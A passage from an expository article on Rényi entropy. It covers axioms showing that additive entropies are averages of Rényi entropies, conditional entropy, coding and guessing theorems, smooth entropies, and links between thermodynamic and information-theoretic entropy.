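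Taking more copies of P and Q does not make them comparable. Rényi entropy is additive, so a thousand copies of a distribution have a thousand times the Rényi entropy of one. A thousand copies of P therefore still have more entropy than a thousand copies of Q at some orders and less at others, just as P and Q do.

### From many copies back to one

Let H be any measure that meets the four conditions, even one for which nobody has a formula. If n copies of A majorize n copies of B, the condition on mixing gives an inequality between the copies, and additivity carries it back to the originals:

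n H(A) = H(n copies of A) ≤ H(n copies of B) = n H(B).

Dividing by n gives H(A) ≤ H(B). So if every Rényi entropy is strictly lower for A than for B, no measure that meets the conditions can be higher for A than for B.

Suppose the Rényi entropies of A never exceed those of B but equal them at some orders. Adding one fair coin to m copies of B raises their Rényi entropy by ln 2 at every order, so it is strictly greater than that of m copies of A. The argument then gives H(A) ≤ H(B) + (ln 2)/m. This holds for every m, so H(A) ≤ H(B).

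An even shorter proof for A and B uses only one copy of each, together with an independent coin with distribution (0.6, 0.4). The running totals over the joint outcomes are 0.30, 0.50, 0.65, 0.80, 0.90 and 1 for A, and 0.24, 0.48, 0.64, 0.80, 0.86 and 0.92 for B, which needs two more outcomes to reach 1. So A with the coin majorizes B with the coin. By additivity, the coin adds the same amount to both entropies, so H(A) ≤ H(B). Researchers call such a coin a catalyst because it makes the conversion possible and is unchanged at the end. Farooq, Fritz and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix majorization in large samples*, point out that a catalyst exists whenever several copies of one distribution majorize as many copies of another.

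Jensen also worked out how many copies of one distribution mixing can turn into a given number of copies of another. In the long run, the maximum number of copies of the first per copy of the second is the smallest ratio, over all orders, of the second's Rényi entropy to the first's. For fair coins and P the smallest ratio is 0.511/0.693 = 0.737, so mixing can turn at most about 737 fair coins into 1,000 copies of P. Similarly, it can turn about 631 copies of P into 1,000 fair coins. Every measure that meets the conditions must therefore give P between 0.737 and 1.585 times the entropy of a fair coin. In natural units these limits are 0.511 and 1.099, the min-entropy and the Hartley entropy of P. Gour and Tomamichel had already proved by a different method that these two entropies bound every other one, for every distribution.

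### Where the weights come from

A distribution's Rényi entropy, plotted against the order from 0 to infinity, is a continuous curve that never rises. For the bent coin, it falls from 0.693 towards 0.223. If one distribution's curve is nowhere above another's, then by the argument from copies, the first distribution's H is no higher than the second's. Two distributions with the same curve therefore have the same H, so H depends only on the curve.

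Combining independent systems adds their curves, and by additivity it also adds their values of H. H is therefore an additive function of the curve, and it never assigns a lower value to a higher curve. If the curve had only three points, with heights x, y and z, H would have to be a weighted sum, ax + by + cz. No weight could be negative, because then raising one point would lower H. For a continuous curve, the sum becomes an integral over the orders, by the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem.

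The theorem applies to rules defined on all continuous curves, but H is so far defined only on curves that come from distributions. H can be extended to all continuous curves because, for any given curve, enough fair coins together have a higher one. The weights add up to 1 because a fair coin's Rényi entropy is ln 2 at every order and its H must also be ln 2.

Rubboli and colleagues outline this direct proof, but the result first came from work on divergences, which measure how different two distributions are. Mu and colleagues studied experiments that test a hypothesis, such as a vaccine trial. Each experiment has one distribution of results if the hypothesis is true and another if it is false. They proved that, borderline cases aside, many observations from one experiment are more informative than equally many from another exactly when the first experiment's Rényi divergences are higher.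 The comparison can change with the number of observations. In one of their examples, two observations from the first experiment are at least as good as two from the second for every purpose, but this is no longer true with three observations from each.

They then reasoned back to a single observation, as above. They concluded that a divergence must be a weighted combination of Rényi divergences if it is additive, never grows when someone discards information, and is finite in ordinary cases. One use they suggest is in economics, where a divergence could stand for the price of an experiment. Additivity would then mean that each further independent observation costs the same.

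Gour and Tomamichel connected this result to entropy by proving that entropies correspond one to one with divergences that are additive, never grow under processing, and are continuous in the second distribution. To get an entropy from a divergence, take a distribution over n outcomes and subtract its divergence from the equally likely case from ln n. To get a divergence from an entropy, they split outcomes into equal parts, as the five tickets did for the bent coin. For example, to compare a fair coin with the bent one, split heads into four parts. The bent coin becomes five equally likely tickets and the fair coin becomes (0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.5). The divergence of the fair coin from the bent one is ln 5 minus the entropy of that distribution, which for Shannon entropy is 1.609 − 1.386 = 0.223. Gour and Tomamichel left open whether every entropy is an average of Rényi entropies,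 and the theorem on divergences shows that it is.

### Conditional entropy

Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), measures how uncertain X is to an observer who already knows Y. For Shannon entropy, the standard definition is the ordinary average of the entropy of X given each possible value of Y. For the other Rényi orders, researchers have proposed many definitions, which can differ widely.

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it prints 0, and on tails it prints a number from 1 to 100, all equally likely. How uncertain is the printed number to someone who saw the coin? After heads the entropy is 0, and after tails it is ln 100 = 4.605. Four published definitions combine these as follows at order 2:

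| Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cachin: ordinary average of the entropies | ½ × 0 + ½ × 4.605 | 2.303 |
| Arimoto: average of the square roots of Σ p² | −2 ln(½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1) | 1.196 |
| Hayashi, Škorić and others: average of Σ p² | −ln(½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) | 0.683 |
| Renner and Wolf: the smallest entropy | the smaller of 0 and 4.605 | 0 |

Rubboli and colleagues brought order to these definitions in January 2026. They kept additivity and the fair coin and adapted the other conditions to an observer. Relabelling X must change nothing even if the labels depend on Y, and processing or discarding Y must never lower the uncertainty about X. Their proof follows the same route as the one for plain entropy, from many copies back to one. It shows that every measure that meets the conditions is an average of expressions of the form

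(1/t) ln Σ P(y) exp(t · h(y)),

and their limits. Here the sum runs over the values y of Y, and h(y) is a weighted average of the Rényi entropies of X when Y = y. There are thus two things to choose. One is the weights on the orders, as before. The other is the number t, which determines how to average over what the observer might learn. When t is close to 0 the average is nearly the ordinary one. When t is strongly negative, the cases that leave the observer least uncertain dominate, and when t is positive the most uncertain cases count for more.

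Some combinations of t and the weights violate the conditions. A positive t allows only orders below 1, and an inequality limits how much weight can be close to 1. A negative t allows any weights on orders from 0 to 1. It also allows a single order above 1, but only if there is no weight at exactly 1 and another inequality holds. If all the weight is on order 2, this inequality requires t to be −½ or less. Arimoto's definition has t = −½, the largest value allowed. Hayashi and Škorić's has t = −1, and Renner and Wolf's is the limit as t goes to minus infinity.

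Cachin's average corresponds to t = 0, which the theorem permits only for orders from 0 to 1. At order 2, it would imply that seeing the machine's coin increases uncertainty. Someone who did not see the coin faces a probability of 0.5 for the number 0 and 0.005 for each of the others, which gives an order-2 entropy of 1.376. Cachin's average for someone who saw the coin is higher, at 2.303. This problem disappears at order 1, because the Shannon entropy without seeing the coin is 2.996, which is above 2.303.

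In the first version of the paper, the proof that no other combinations are possible needed an extra technical assumption, which the authors conjectured was unnecessary. They proved the conjecture for the second version with help from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. They also used the model to help them translate the results about t and the weights into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

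### Tsallis entropy and the choice of order

The theorem for plain entropy excludes Tsallis entropies of every order except 1 because they aren't additive. They meet the other conditions, since relabelling doesn't change them, mixing never lowers them, and multiplying by a constant can give the fair coin the right score. Gour and Tomamichel don't count them as entropies, though they acknowledge that others use the word differently. They require additivity because information theory is largely about rates, such as the number of bits per symbol in a long message, and a measure must be additive to describe a rate.

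This exclusion applies to the amounts Tsallis entropy assigns, not to its rankings, which match those of the Rényi entropy of the same order. For example, both entropies rank P above Q at order 3, where the Tsallis values are 0.384 for P and 0.375 for Q, and Q above P at order 4, where they are 0.289 for P and 0.292 for Q.

The four conditions give no reason to prefer one order to another, or a single order to a mixture. Shannon entropy puts all the weight on order 1, and singling it out requires a further condition, such as grouping. The conditions also don't determine whether P or Q is more uncertain, since some measures that satisfy all four rank P higher and others rank Q higher. Choosing between these measures requires saying what the number is for, such as compressing a message or judging how easily someone could guess a password.

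## Proofs about tasks, and the conditions under which the entropies agree

Once we specify the task, a theorem often determines which entropy to use. The theorems below cover compressing messages, guessing secrets and counting species. They give different values for the bent coin (0.8, 0.2), and the differences disappear only under certain conditions. Code lengths are in bits, so the coin's Shannon entropy is given here as 0.722 bits rather than 0.500 nats.

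### Average code length

A code gives each outcome a string of zeros and ones, its codeword. If no codeword is the beginning of another, a reader can decode a long message without separators. Of all infinite binary strings, a fraction 2^−ℓ begin with a given codeword of length ℓ. No infinite string can begin with two different codewords of such a code, so the fractions for all the codewords add up to at most 1. This limits how many codewords can be short. For example, a codeword of length 1 takes up half of the total.

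Suppose a code uses the whole budget, and write q for the fraction 2^−ℓ that each codeword claims. The average length is then

Σ p log₂(1/q) = H(P) + Σ p log₂(p/q).

The last term is the relative entropy of P with respect to Q, written D(P‖Q). It is the best known of the divergences from the previous section, and is zero if P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. So no code can have an average length below H(P), and leaving part of the budget unused makes the average longer. The ideal length for an outcome is −log₂ p, which is rarely a whole number, but as Landsman shows, rounding it up adds less than one bit.

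One toss of the bent coin needs a codeword of one bit, although its entropy is only 0.722 bits. Coding two tosses at a time, with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 for the four results from most to least likely, takes an average of 1.56 bits per pair, or 0.78 per toss. The best code for three tosses at a time averages 0.728 bits per toss. Longer blocks spread the extra length from rounding to whole bits over more tosses, so the average per toss approaches 0.722.

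### Code length when long codewords cost more

The average length is the wrong target if long codewords do extra damage, for example by overflowing a buffer. In 1965 L. Lorne Campbell proposed to minimise

(1/ρ) log₂ Σ p 2^(ρℓ), with ρ greater than 0.

At ρ = 1, each additional bit doubles a codeword's contribution to the sum. Campbell proved that no code can bring this cost below the Rényi entropy of order α = 1/(1 + ρ), and that codes for long blocks can come arbitrarily close to it. The ideal codeword length for an outcome with probability p is −log₂(p^α / Σ p^α). *Source coding with escort distributions and Renyi entropy bounds* (2011) explains that this can give unlikely outcomes shorter codewords than Shannon's rule would.

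Take four letters with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Codeword lengths | Average length | Campbell's cost at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1.80 | 2.07 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Lower limit | 1.76 (Shannon) | 1.88 (Rényi, order ½) |

The first code is better by Shannon's criterion and the second by Campbell's. As ρ falls to 0, Campbell's measure becomes the ordinary average length. As ρ grows, the longest codeword increasingly dominates the measure, and the order of the entropy falls towards 0, which is Hartley's case. *Guessing under source uncertainty* states the theorem for values of ρ between −1 and 0 as well, which correspond to orders above 1.

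*On nonlinear compression costs* (2023) adapts arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, to Campbell's exponential cost. For independent symbols, the adapted method comes arbitrarily close to the Rényi limit. It also cut the cost considerably on a real dataset with highly correlated symbols, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Another reason to use this cost, according to the paper, is that minimising it can also minimise the chance that a codeword exceeds a chosen length. The usual motivation is still buffer overflow, as in *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding* (2026).

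### The number of guesses

Suppose an attacker tries passwords one at a time and learns after each try whether it was right. The best strategy is to try them from most to least likely. James Massey proved that Shannon entropy gives a lower bound on the average number of guesses but, in general, no upper bound. *Guesswork, large deviations and Shannon entropy* (2012) notes that this raised serious doubts about using Shannon entropy to measure how hard a password is to guess.

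For example, suppose 99% of users keep a default password and the other 1% pick one of a million alternatives at random. The Shannon entropy is 0.28 bits, less than that of a fair coin. But the average number of guesses needed is about 5,001, because the passwords of the other 1% take about half a million guesses on average.

In 1996 Erdal Arikan found the entropy that does work. It is the Rényi entropy of order ½, and the upper bound has a short proof. Let G(x) be the number of guesses needed when the answer is x. Every outcome y that the attacker tries up to and including x is at least as likely as x, so √(p(y)/p(x)) is at least 1. Adding this ratio over all outcomes y therefore gives at least G(x). If we now average over x, we get

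average number of guesses ≤ Σ p(x) Σ √(p(y)/p(x)) = (Σ √p)²,

and (Σ √p)² is the exponential of the order-½ entropy. In the other direction, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the average is at least this number divided by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/M, where M is the number of outcomes. The divisor is at most 1 + ln M, which is small compared with the numbers of guesses that matter in practice. For the passwords above, (Σ √p)² is about 10,200 and the divisor is less than 15.

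The bent coin gives (√0.8 + √0.2)² = 1.8. For 1,000 tosses, the average number of guesses is therefore at least 2^838 and at most 1.8^1,000, which is about 2^848. A fair coin tossed 722 times has the same total Shannon entropy but needs only about 2^721 guesses on average. *Guesswork Subject to a Total Entropy Budget* (2017) proves the general result, which it describes as counterintuitive, that for a fixed total Shannon entropy, a less uniform source takes more guesses on average.

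The order depends on the kind of attacker. Arikan's theorem also covers the average of G^ρ, for which the order is 1/(1 + ρ), as in Campbell's theorem. A quantum computer can search a list in a number of steps proportional to the square root of the number of guesses, so *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) uses ρ = ½, which gives order ⅔. For the 1,000 tosses, this is about 2^401 steps. For an attacker who guesses at random and forgets earlier guesses, the order is ½ again, and the relation is now exact. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026), which applies these results to the outputs of language models, proves that such an attacker does best by guessing each outcome with a probability proportional to √p. For one toss of the bent coin, the attacker should guess heads two times in three, and will need 1.8 guesses on average.

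### One guess

An attacker's best chance of guessing a key in one try is the probability of the most likely key, which is 2 to the power of minus the min-entropy in bits. Suppose a faulty device produces a key of 128 zeros a quarter of the time and otherwise a random 128-bit key. The key's Shannon entropy is about 97 bits, but its min-entropy is only 2 bits, because an attacker who guesses all zeros succeeds one time in four. This is why cryptographers mostly work with min-entropy and other orders above 1, while orders below 1 matter more for compression, as *Smooth Rényi Entropy of Ergodic Quantum Information Sources* (2007) explains.

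### The effective number of species

The ecologists' effective number of species, or Hill number, can be written as (Σ p^α)^(1/(1 − α)).

Suppose a forest has 16 equally common species and a fire wipes out eight of them, leaving the rest equally common. The Shannon entropy falls by only a quarter, from 2.77 to 2.08, but the Hill number of every order falls by half, from 16 to 8. More generally, if two islands of equal population have the same pattern of abundances but no species in common, together they have twice the Hill number of either. Pooling them halves each probability and doubles the number of terms, which multiplies Σ p^α by 2^(1 − α), and raising the sum to the power 1/(1 − α) turns this factor into 2.

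The Hill number of order 2 is 1 divided by the chance that two randomly chosen individuals belong to the same species. If one in five random pairs is of the same species, an ecologist can estimate that there are effectively five species without identifying all the rare ones.

### When the answers converge

For the bent coin, the tasks give these values:

| Task | Order | Bits per toss |
|---|---|---|
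| Give every possible result a label of the same length | 0 | 1.000 |
| Guess until right | ½ | 0.848 |
| Compress to the shortest average length | 1 | 0.722 |
| Match two independent draws | 2 | 0.556 |
| Guess right the first time | Infinity | 0.322 |

All the rows would agree if the coin were fair. With n equally likely outcomes, Σ p^α is n^(1 − α), so the Rényi entropy is ln n at every order. The converse also holds: if two different orders give the same value, all the outcomes that can happen are equally likely. (Tsallis entropies of different orders don't agree even then, but each of them depends only on n.)

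Tossing the bent coin more times isn't enough to make its entropies agree. Rényi entropy is additive, so 1,000 tosses have a min-entropy of 322 bits and a Hartley entropy of 1,000 bits. But nearly all of this difference comes from sequences that we will almost certainly never see.

A sequence of 1,000 tosses with k heads has a surprise of 2,322 − 2k bits. The expected number of heads is 800, which gives a surprise of 722 bits, the Shannon entropy. In 99% of cases there are between 767 and 833 heads, so the surprise is between 656 and 788 bits. Almost all the probability therefore lies on about 2^722 of the 2^1,000 possible sequences, and these have nearly the same surprise per toss. The most likely sequence is all heads, which is 2^400 times as likely as any particular sequence with 800 heads. It determines the min-entropy, even though it will almost certainly never occur.

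Smooth entropies leave out such cases. As *A Fully Quantum Asymptotic Equipartition Property* (2008) describes them informally, the smooth min-entropy ignores the most probable outcomes, up to a small total probability ε, and takes the min-entropy of the rest. The smooth max-entropy ignores the least probable outcomes and is closely related to the Hartley entropy of the rest. With ε at 1%, the results for the bent coin are approximately:

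| Tosses | Smooth min-entropy per toss | Smooth max-entropy per toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.664 | 0.773 |
| 100,000 | 0.716 | 0.728 |

Both tend to 0.722, and so do the smooth versions of the other Rényi entropies. *A Framework for Non-Asymptotic Quantum Information Theory* (2012) sketches a proof for min-entropy. For any order α above 1, the smooth min-entropy is at least the Rényi entropy of order α minus log₂(1/ε)/(α − 1). The Rényi entropy grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but the subtracted term is fixed, so its contribution per toss tends to zero. Choosing α close enough to 1 then brings the Rényi entropy as close to Shannon's as we like. For 1,000 tosses, an order of 1.1 guarantees at least 634 bits, while the actual smooth min-entropy is 664. *On the randomness of independent experiments* instead fixes the gap per toss between smooth and Shannon entropy, and gives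 an explicit bound showing that the probability we have to ignore falls exponentially with the number of tosses.

This linking theorem applies to tasks that tolerate a small chance of failure. The smooth max-entropy determines how long labels of equal length must be if we may leave a few results unlabelled, and the smooth min-entropy determines how many nearly perfect random bits we can extract from a source, as *On the Smooth Renyi Entropy and Variable-Length Source Coding Allowing Errors* (2015) notes. For the bent coin, both quantities approach 0.722 bits per toss.

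The *average* number of guesses doesn't converge in this way, because it includes the rare sequences that take an enormous number of guesses. *Guesswork, large deviations and Shannon entropy* proves that averaging the logarithm of the number of guesses instead does give Shannon entropy per toss in the limit.

*Asymptotic Expansions of Smooth Rényi Entropies and Their Applications* (2020) points out that smooth entropies are not additive in general, so the theorem that every additive entropy is an average of Rényi entropies does not apply to them.

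The same convergence occurs in thermodynamics. In *Smooth entropy in axiomatic thermodynamics*, Weilenmann, Krämer Gabriel and colleagues (2018) study which changes of state are possible when nothing in the surroundings may change except the height of a weight. If small errors are acceptable, the answer depends on the smooth min- and max-entropies. For many independent copies of a system, the quantum counterpart of Shannon entropy is enough on its own.

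### Relative entropy and rare events

Landsman argues that Shannon entropy is best seen as a special case of relative entropy, one that compares a distribution with n equally likely outcomes. As in the previous section, subtracting the divergence from ln n gives the entropy. The same subtraction with the Rényi divergence, ln(Σ p^α q^(1 − α)) / (α − 1), gives the Rényi entropy of order α.

His reason is that relative entropies appear in theorems about large deviations, which are results far from what we expect. Sanov's theorem implies that the chance that n draws from Q have frequencies close to P falls roughly as e^(−nD(P‖Q)). For example, the relative entropy of the bent coin with respect to a fair one is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193. The chance that a fair coin lands heads about 800 times in 1,000 is therefore roughly e^(−193), or 2^−278. This agrees with the count above, in which about 2^722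 of the 2^1,000 sequences were typical of the bent coin.

Large deviations also explain why guessing leads to Rényi entropy. *Universal Randomized Guessing with Application to Asynchronous Decentralized Brute-Force Attacks* (2018) gives the formula

ρ H_α(P) = the largest value of ρ H(Q) − D(Q‖P) over all distributions Q, with α = 1/(1 + ρ).

For the bent coin at ρ = 1, the largest value occurs at Q = (⅔, ⅓). The probability of getting only 667 heads in 1,000 tosses is about 2^−70, but guessing such a run takes about 2^918 tries. These runs therefore contribute about 2^848 to the average, more than the typical runs do. *Guessing Revisited* (2010) uses a similar formula to show that Campbell's coding problem has the same limit.

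Landsman's other main application is hypothesis testing. Suppose we know that a coin is either the bent one or a fair one, and we must decide which after N tosses. How fast the errors shrink depends on which error we care about:

- We may accept a fixed chance, say 1%, of calling the bent coin fair. By Stein's theorem, the smallest possible chance of calling a fair coin bent then falls roughly as e^(−0.193N). The rate is ln 2 minus the Shannon entropy, whatever percentage we chose.
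- We may want the sum of the two error probabilities to be as small as possible. By Chernoff's theorem, it falls roughly as e^(−0.053N), and it is at most about 0.5% after 100 tosses. The rate is the largest value of (1 − α)(ln 2 − H_α) for orders between 0 and 1, and for this coin the best order is about 0.48.
- We may require the chance of calling the bent coin fair to fall at least as fast as e^(−rN). By Hoeffding's theorem, the rate for the other error is then the largest value of ln 2 − H_α − rα/(1 − α), again for orders between 0 and 1.

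In the third case, the best order is close to 1 when r is small and falls as r rises. The requirements of the test determine the order, so nobody has to choose it in advance.

### Where the agreement breaks down

The smooth entropies converge only if the surprise per draw settles on a single value. It does for independent draws and for many sources with limited memory, but it may not when early events permanently change what happens later.

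Thurner, Corominas-Murtra and Hanel (2017), in *The three faces of entropy for complex systems*, separate three concepts that share Shannon's formula when draws are independent:

- The information rate is the surprise per draw of a typical sequence, and therefore the length of its best code.
- The extensive entropy is a quantity that grows in proportion to the size of the system, as thermodynamic entropy does.
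- The maximum-entropy functional is the logarithm of the number of sequences with given frequencies, on a suitable scale. It helps to predict which frequencies are most likely.

N independent draws have about e^(NH) typical sequences, each with probability about e^(−NH). The surprise per draw is therefore H, and the logarithm of the number of typical sequences is proportional to N. Counting the sequences with given frequencies also gives H per draw.

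Different entropy formulas can give the same value. Thurner and colleagues consider a ball that repeatedly jumps to a random lower stair, and restarts at a random stair after it reaches the bottom. Each descent visits a stair at most once, so there are fewer possible sequences than for independent draws, and the maximum-entropy functional is no longer Shannon's. But when the number of stairs W is large, both this functional and the information rate are about 1 + ½ ln W.

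In a Pólya urn, the values differ as well. We draw a ball, put it back and add more balls of the same colour, which makes that colour likelier next time. Let q be the initial share of a colour and γ the number of balls added each time divided by the initial total. Thurner and colleagues derive the following for runs in which one colour takes over, where N is the number of draws and q in the first two rows is the winner's initial share:

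| Concept | Independent draws | Pólya urn with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Information rate | −Σ p ln p | ((1 − q)/γ) × (ln N)/N |
| Extensive entropy | −Σ p ln p | Tsallis entropy of order 1 − γ/(1 − q), up to a constant factor |
| Maximum-entropy functional | −Σ p ln p | −Σ ln p |

An urn that starts with one red and one blue ball and gains one ball per draw shows where these come from. Here q and γ are both ½. After n reds in a row, the chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance of N reds in a row is 1/(N + 1). The surprise of the whole run is only ln(N + 1), so the surprise per draw tends to zero as N grows.

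The effective number of different histories also grows in proportion to N rather than exponentially, so its logarithm is not extensive. The table gives Tsallis entropy of order 0, which is W − 1 for W equally likely outcomes and does grow in proportion to N.

The third formula results from a cancellation. The number of sequences with given frequencies is the same as for independent draws, but reinforcement makes each sequence less likely by a factor of almost that number. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, shows that this leaves Σ (q/γ − 1) ln p, plus a constant, as the logarithm of the probability of those frequencies. The −Σ ln p in the table is the part that doesn't depend on q or γ.

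Korbel's review also points out that in the classical urn, where the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to its number of balls, the frequencies in each run settle to a random limit that depends on the early draws. For one colour to take over completely, its chance must grow faster than in proportion. The first two formulas for the urn therefore apply to such nonlinear urns, or to the occasional run of a classical urn that one colour happens to dominate.

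The convergence still fails for the classical urn. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, every number of reds from 0 to N is equally likely, so a run may settle at 50% red or at 99%. The first kind of run has a surprise of about 1 bit per draw, and the second about 0.08. If we again ignore 1% of the probability, the smooth min-entropy tends to about 0.05 bits per draw and the smooth max-entropy to almost exactly 1, and further draws do not bring them closer.

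## Derivations and experiments that link heat to information

Thermodynamic entropy is the hardest member of the family to connect to the others, because Clausius defined it by heat and temperature, while the others depend only on probabilities. Scientists still routinely convert between them. *What Is Entropy?* (Baez, 2024) is a short course built around explaining why hydrogen gas at room temperature and pressure has an entropy of about 23 bits per molecule. Dividing the measured entropy per molecule by k ln 2 converts it from joules per kelvin to bits. Baez interprets the result as information about the gas that we lack but could in principle learn. This interpretation makes sense only if heat divided by temperature can also measure uncertainty.

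### Jaynes's derivation of Clausius's relation

In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), the American physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed connecting heat and information by treating statistical mechanics as inference from incomplete knowledge. Suppose we know the average energy U of a body and nothing else about which microstate it is in. Many probability distributions over the microstates have this average. Jaynes's rule is to choose the one with the largest Shannon entropy, because any other would assume information we don't have.

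If we set k to 1, so that temperature has the units of energy, the rule gives a microstate of energy E the probability

p = e^(−E/T) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(−E/T),

and T is whatever number makes the average energy come out as U. Physicists already knew this as the thermal (or canonical) distribution, which Gibbs had used for a body in equilibrium with surroundings at temperature T.

Relative entropy gives a short proof. Let P be the thermal distribution and R any other distribution with the same average energy. By definition, D(R‖P) = −H(R) − Σ r ln p. But ln p is −E/T − ln Z, so the last term depends on R only through its average energy, and equals U/T + ln Z. The same calculation for P itself gives H(P) = U/T + ln Z. Therefore

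D(R‖P) = H(P) − H(R).

Relative entropy is positive unless the two distributions are the same, so P has the largest entropy.

Clausius's relation follows from the formula H = U/T + ln Z. Suppose conditions change so slowly that the body always has a thermal distribution. The energies of the microstates may shift, for example because a piston moves. The average shift, Σ p dE, is the work done on the body, and the rest of the change in U is heat, so dQ = dU − Σ p dE. If we now differentiate H, the terms containing dT cancel, and what remains is

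dH = (dU − Σ p dE) / T = dQ/T.

For a body that stays in equilibrium, Shannon entropy therefore changes by exactly the amount that Clausius's definition requires, apart from the constant k.

For example, if a body has two microstates with energies 0 and ln 4, their weights at T = 1 are 1 and ¼. Z is then 1.25, and the thermal distribution is (0.8, 0.2), the same as our bent coin. The average energy is 0.277 and ln Z is 0.223, which add up to the coin's entropy of 0.500 nats.

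Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, does the calculation for a fluid whose particles exert forces on one another, and again finds that the change in Gibbs's entropy equals the integral of dQ/T. He also shows that among all distributions with the right average energy, only the thermal one has a Gibbs entropy as large as the measured thermodynamic entropy.

This inequality gives a very short proof of the second law. A gas starts in equilibrium, and a piston then moves without letting any heat in or out. Liouville's theorem, a result in mechanics, implies that the Gibbs entropy of the exact distribution stays constant throughout. This entropy equals the thermodynamic entropy at the start. Once the gas has settled into equilibrium again, the Gibbs entropy can't exceed the new thermodynamic entropy, provided the distribution still gives the right energy. The new thermodynamic entropy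 is therefore at least as large as the old one.

### Rényi entropy and free energy

Rényi entropy is also linked to ordinary thermodynamics through free energy, F(T) = −T ln Z(T). For a body in equilibrium, free energy is the average energy minus T times the entropy. At a constant temperature, the most work a body can do is the drop in its free energy.

Take a thermal distribution at temperature T₀ and raise each probability to the power α. This turns e^(−E/T₀) into e^(−αE/T₀), which is the weight the microstate would have at temperature T₀/α. Calling the new temperature T, we get

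Σ p^α = Z(T) / Z(T₀)^α, with α = T₀/T.

Taking the logarithm, dividing by 1 − α and multiplying top and bottom by T gives

H_α = (T ln Z(T) − T₀ ln Z(T₀)) / (T − T₀) = −(F(T) − F(T₀)) / (T − T₀).

Baez (2022), in *Rényi Entropy and Free Energy*, describes this as replacing a tangent by a secant. Thermodynamic entropy is minus the slope of the free-energy curve at one temperature, and Rényi entropy is minus the slope of the straight line between two points on the curve. The ratio of the two temperatures is the order. For the two-level body at T₀ = 1, the lines have these slopes:

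| Second temperature T | Order 1/T | F(T) | Rényi entropy at T₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity (limit) | 0 | | 0.693 |
| 2 | ½ | −0.811 | 0.588 |
| 1 (tangent) | 1 | −0.223 | 0.500 |
| ½ | 2 | −0.030 | 0.386 |
| 0 (limit) | Infinity | 0 | 0.223 |

At order 2, for example, the free energy differs by 0.193 over a temperature difference of 0.5, which gives 0.386 again.

Any distribution without zeros is thermal if the energies are chosen as E = −T₀ ln p, so the identity covers every such distribution. The identity appeared in a 1995 textbook on chaotic systems, at least for T₀ = 1, but Baez, who posted the first version of his note in 2011, reports that most people who used Rényi entropy didn't know about it. *Universal proofs of entropic continuity bounds via majorization flow* (2019) uses it to connect limits on changes in Rényi entropy to limits on changes in free energy.

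Following Matteo Polettini, Baez also interprets the formula in terms of work. He writes that if we suddenly divide the temperature by α, the Rényi entropy is the most work the system can do while reaching the new equilibrium, divided by the change in temperature. This interpretation is doubtful, because a drop in free energy equals the available work only when the surroundings stay at the same temperature. If we move the two-level body from surroundings at T = 1 to surroundings at T = ½, the standard formula for the available work gives 0.057, but F(T₀) − F(T) is −0.193.

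A safer interpretation uses the fact that the slope of a line between two points on a curve is the average of the curve's slopes between them. The order-2 entropy of a thermal distribution at T₀ is therefore the average of the system's thermodynamic entropy over all temperatures from T₀/2 to T₀. In principle, we could measure it with a thermometer and a heater.

The identity also shows why we can't always determine which entropy we have by measuring heat. Clausius's definition fixes only *changes* in entropy. For an ideal gas of fixed heat capacity C, the thermodynamic entropy contains the term C ln T, and averaging this from T₀/2 to T₀ gives C ln T₀ plus a constant. Every Rényi entropy of positive order therefore changes by the same amount as Shannon's when we heat or compress the gas. We can distinguish them by measuring heat in the two-level body, because its heat capacity varies with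 temperature.

### Entropy from what can be turned into what

The physicists Elliott Lieb and Jakob Yngvason derived thermodynamic entropy without starting from heat or probability. They ask which states of a body someone can turn into which others when the only other lasting change is in the height of a weight. Weilenmann and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mole of helium. We can double the gas's energy at constant volume by letting a weight fall and stir it, but no process of this kind can undo the stirring. If we instead double the energy by compressing the gas to about 35% of its volume, letting it expand will return it to its original state.

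Lieb and Yngvason assume a few simple properties of this relation. For example, if X can become Y and Y can become Z, then X can become Z. Doubling the amount of every substance changes nothing about what is possible, and we can divide a body in equilibrium into parts and reassemble it. The most demanding assumption is that any two equilibrium states are comparable, meaning that at least one of them can become the other. (They derive this one from further axioms about thermodynamic systems.)

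The entropy of a state X can be measured against two reference states, a low one X₀ and a high one X₁. It is the largest fraction λ such that λ of a mole in state X₁ and 1 − λ of a mole in state X₀ can together be turned into a mole in state X. On this scale, X₀ has entropy 0 and X₁ has entropy 1.

Suppose X₀ is a mole of helium with energy U, X₁ is a mole with energy 4U, and X is a mole with energy 2U, all with the same volume. A small reversible engine runs between half a mole in state X₁ and half a mole in state X₀ until their temperatures are equal. The engine does 0.5U of work lifting the weight and leaves a mole of gas with energy 2U, which is X. The process is reversible, so X has entropy ½. Clausius's formula gives the same value, because the entropy of this gas at constant volume grows with the logarithm of its energy, and ln 2 is half of ln 4.

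Lieb and Yngvason proved that for equilibrium states this is essentially the only measure that adds up over separate bodies, grows in proportion to the amount of substance and never falls in a permitted process. Only its zero point and unit can be chosen. It corresponds to Clausius's entropy, although its definition doesn't use heat or temperature.

*Axiomatic relation between thermodynamic and information-theoretic entropies* (Weilenmann, Kraemer and colleagues, 2017) showed that the same construction applies to microscopic states. The states are now distributions over microstates (or their quantum counterparts). A permitted process may use a helper system if that system ends in the state it started in. One distribution can become another exactly when the first majorizes the second, the same relation as in the theorem about additive entropies. Flat distributions, in which all the microstates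 that can occur are equally likely, take the role of equilibrium states.

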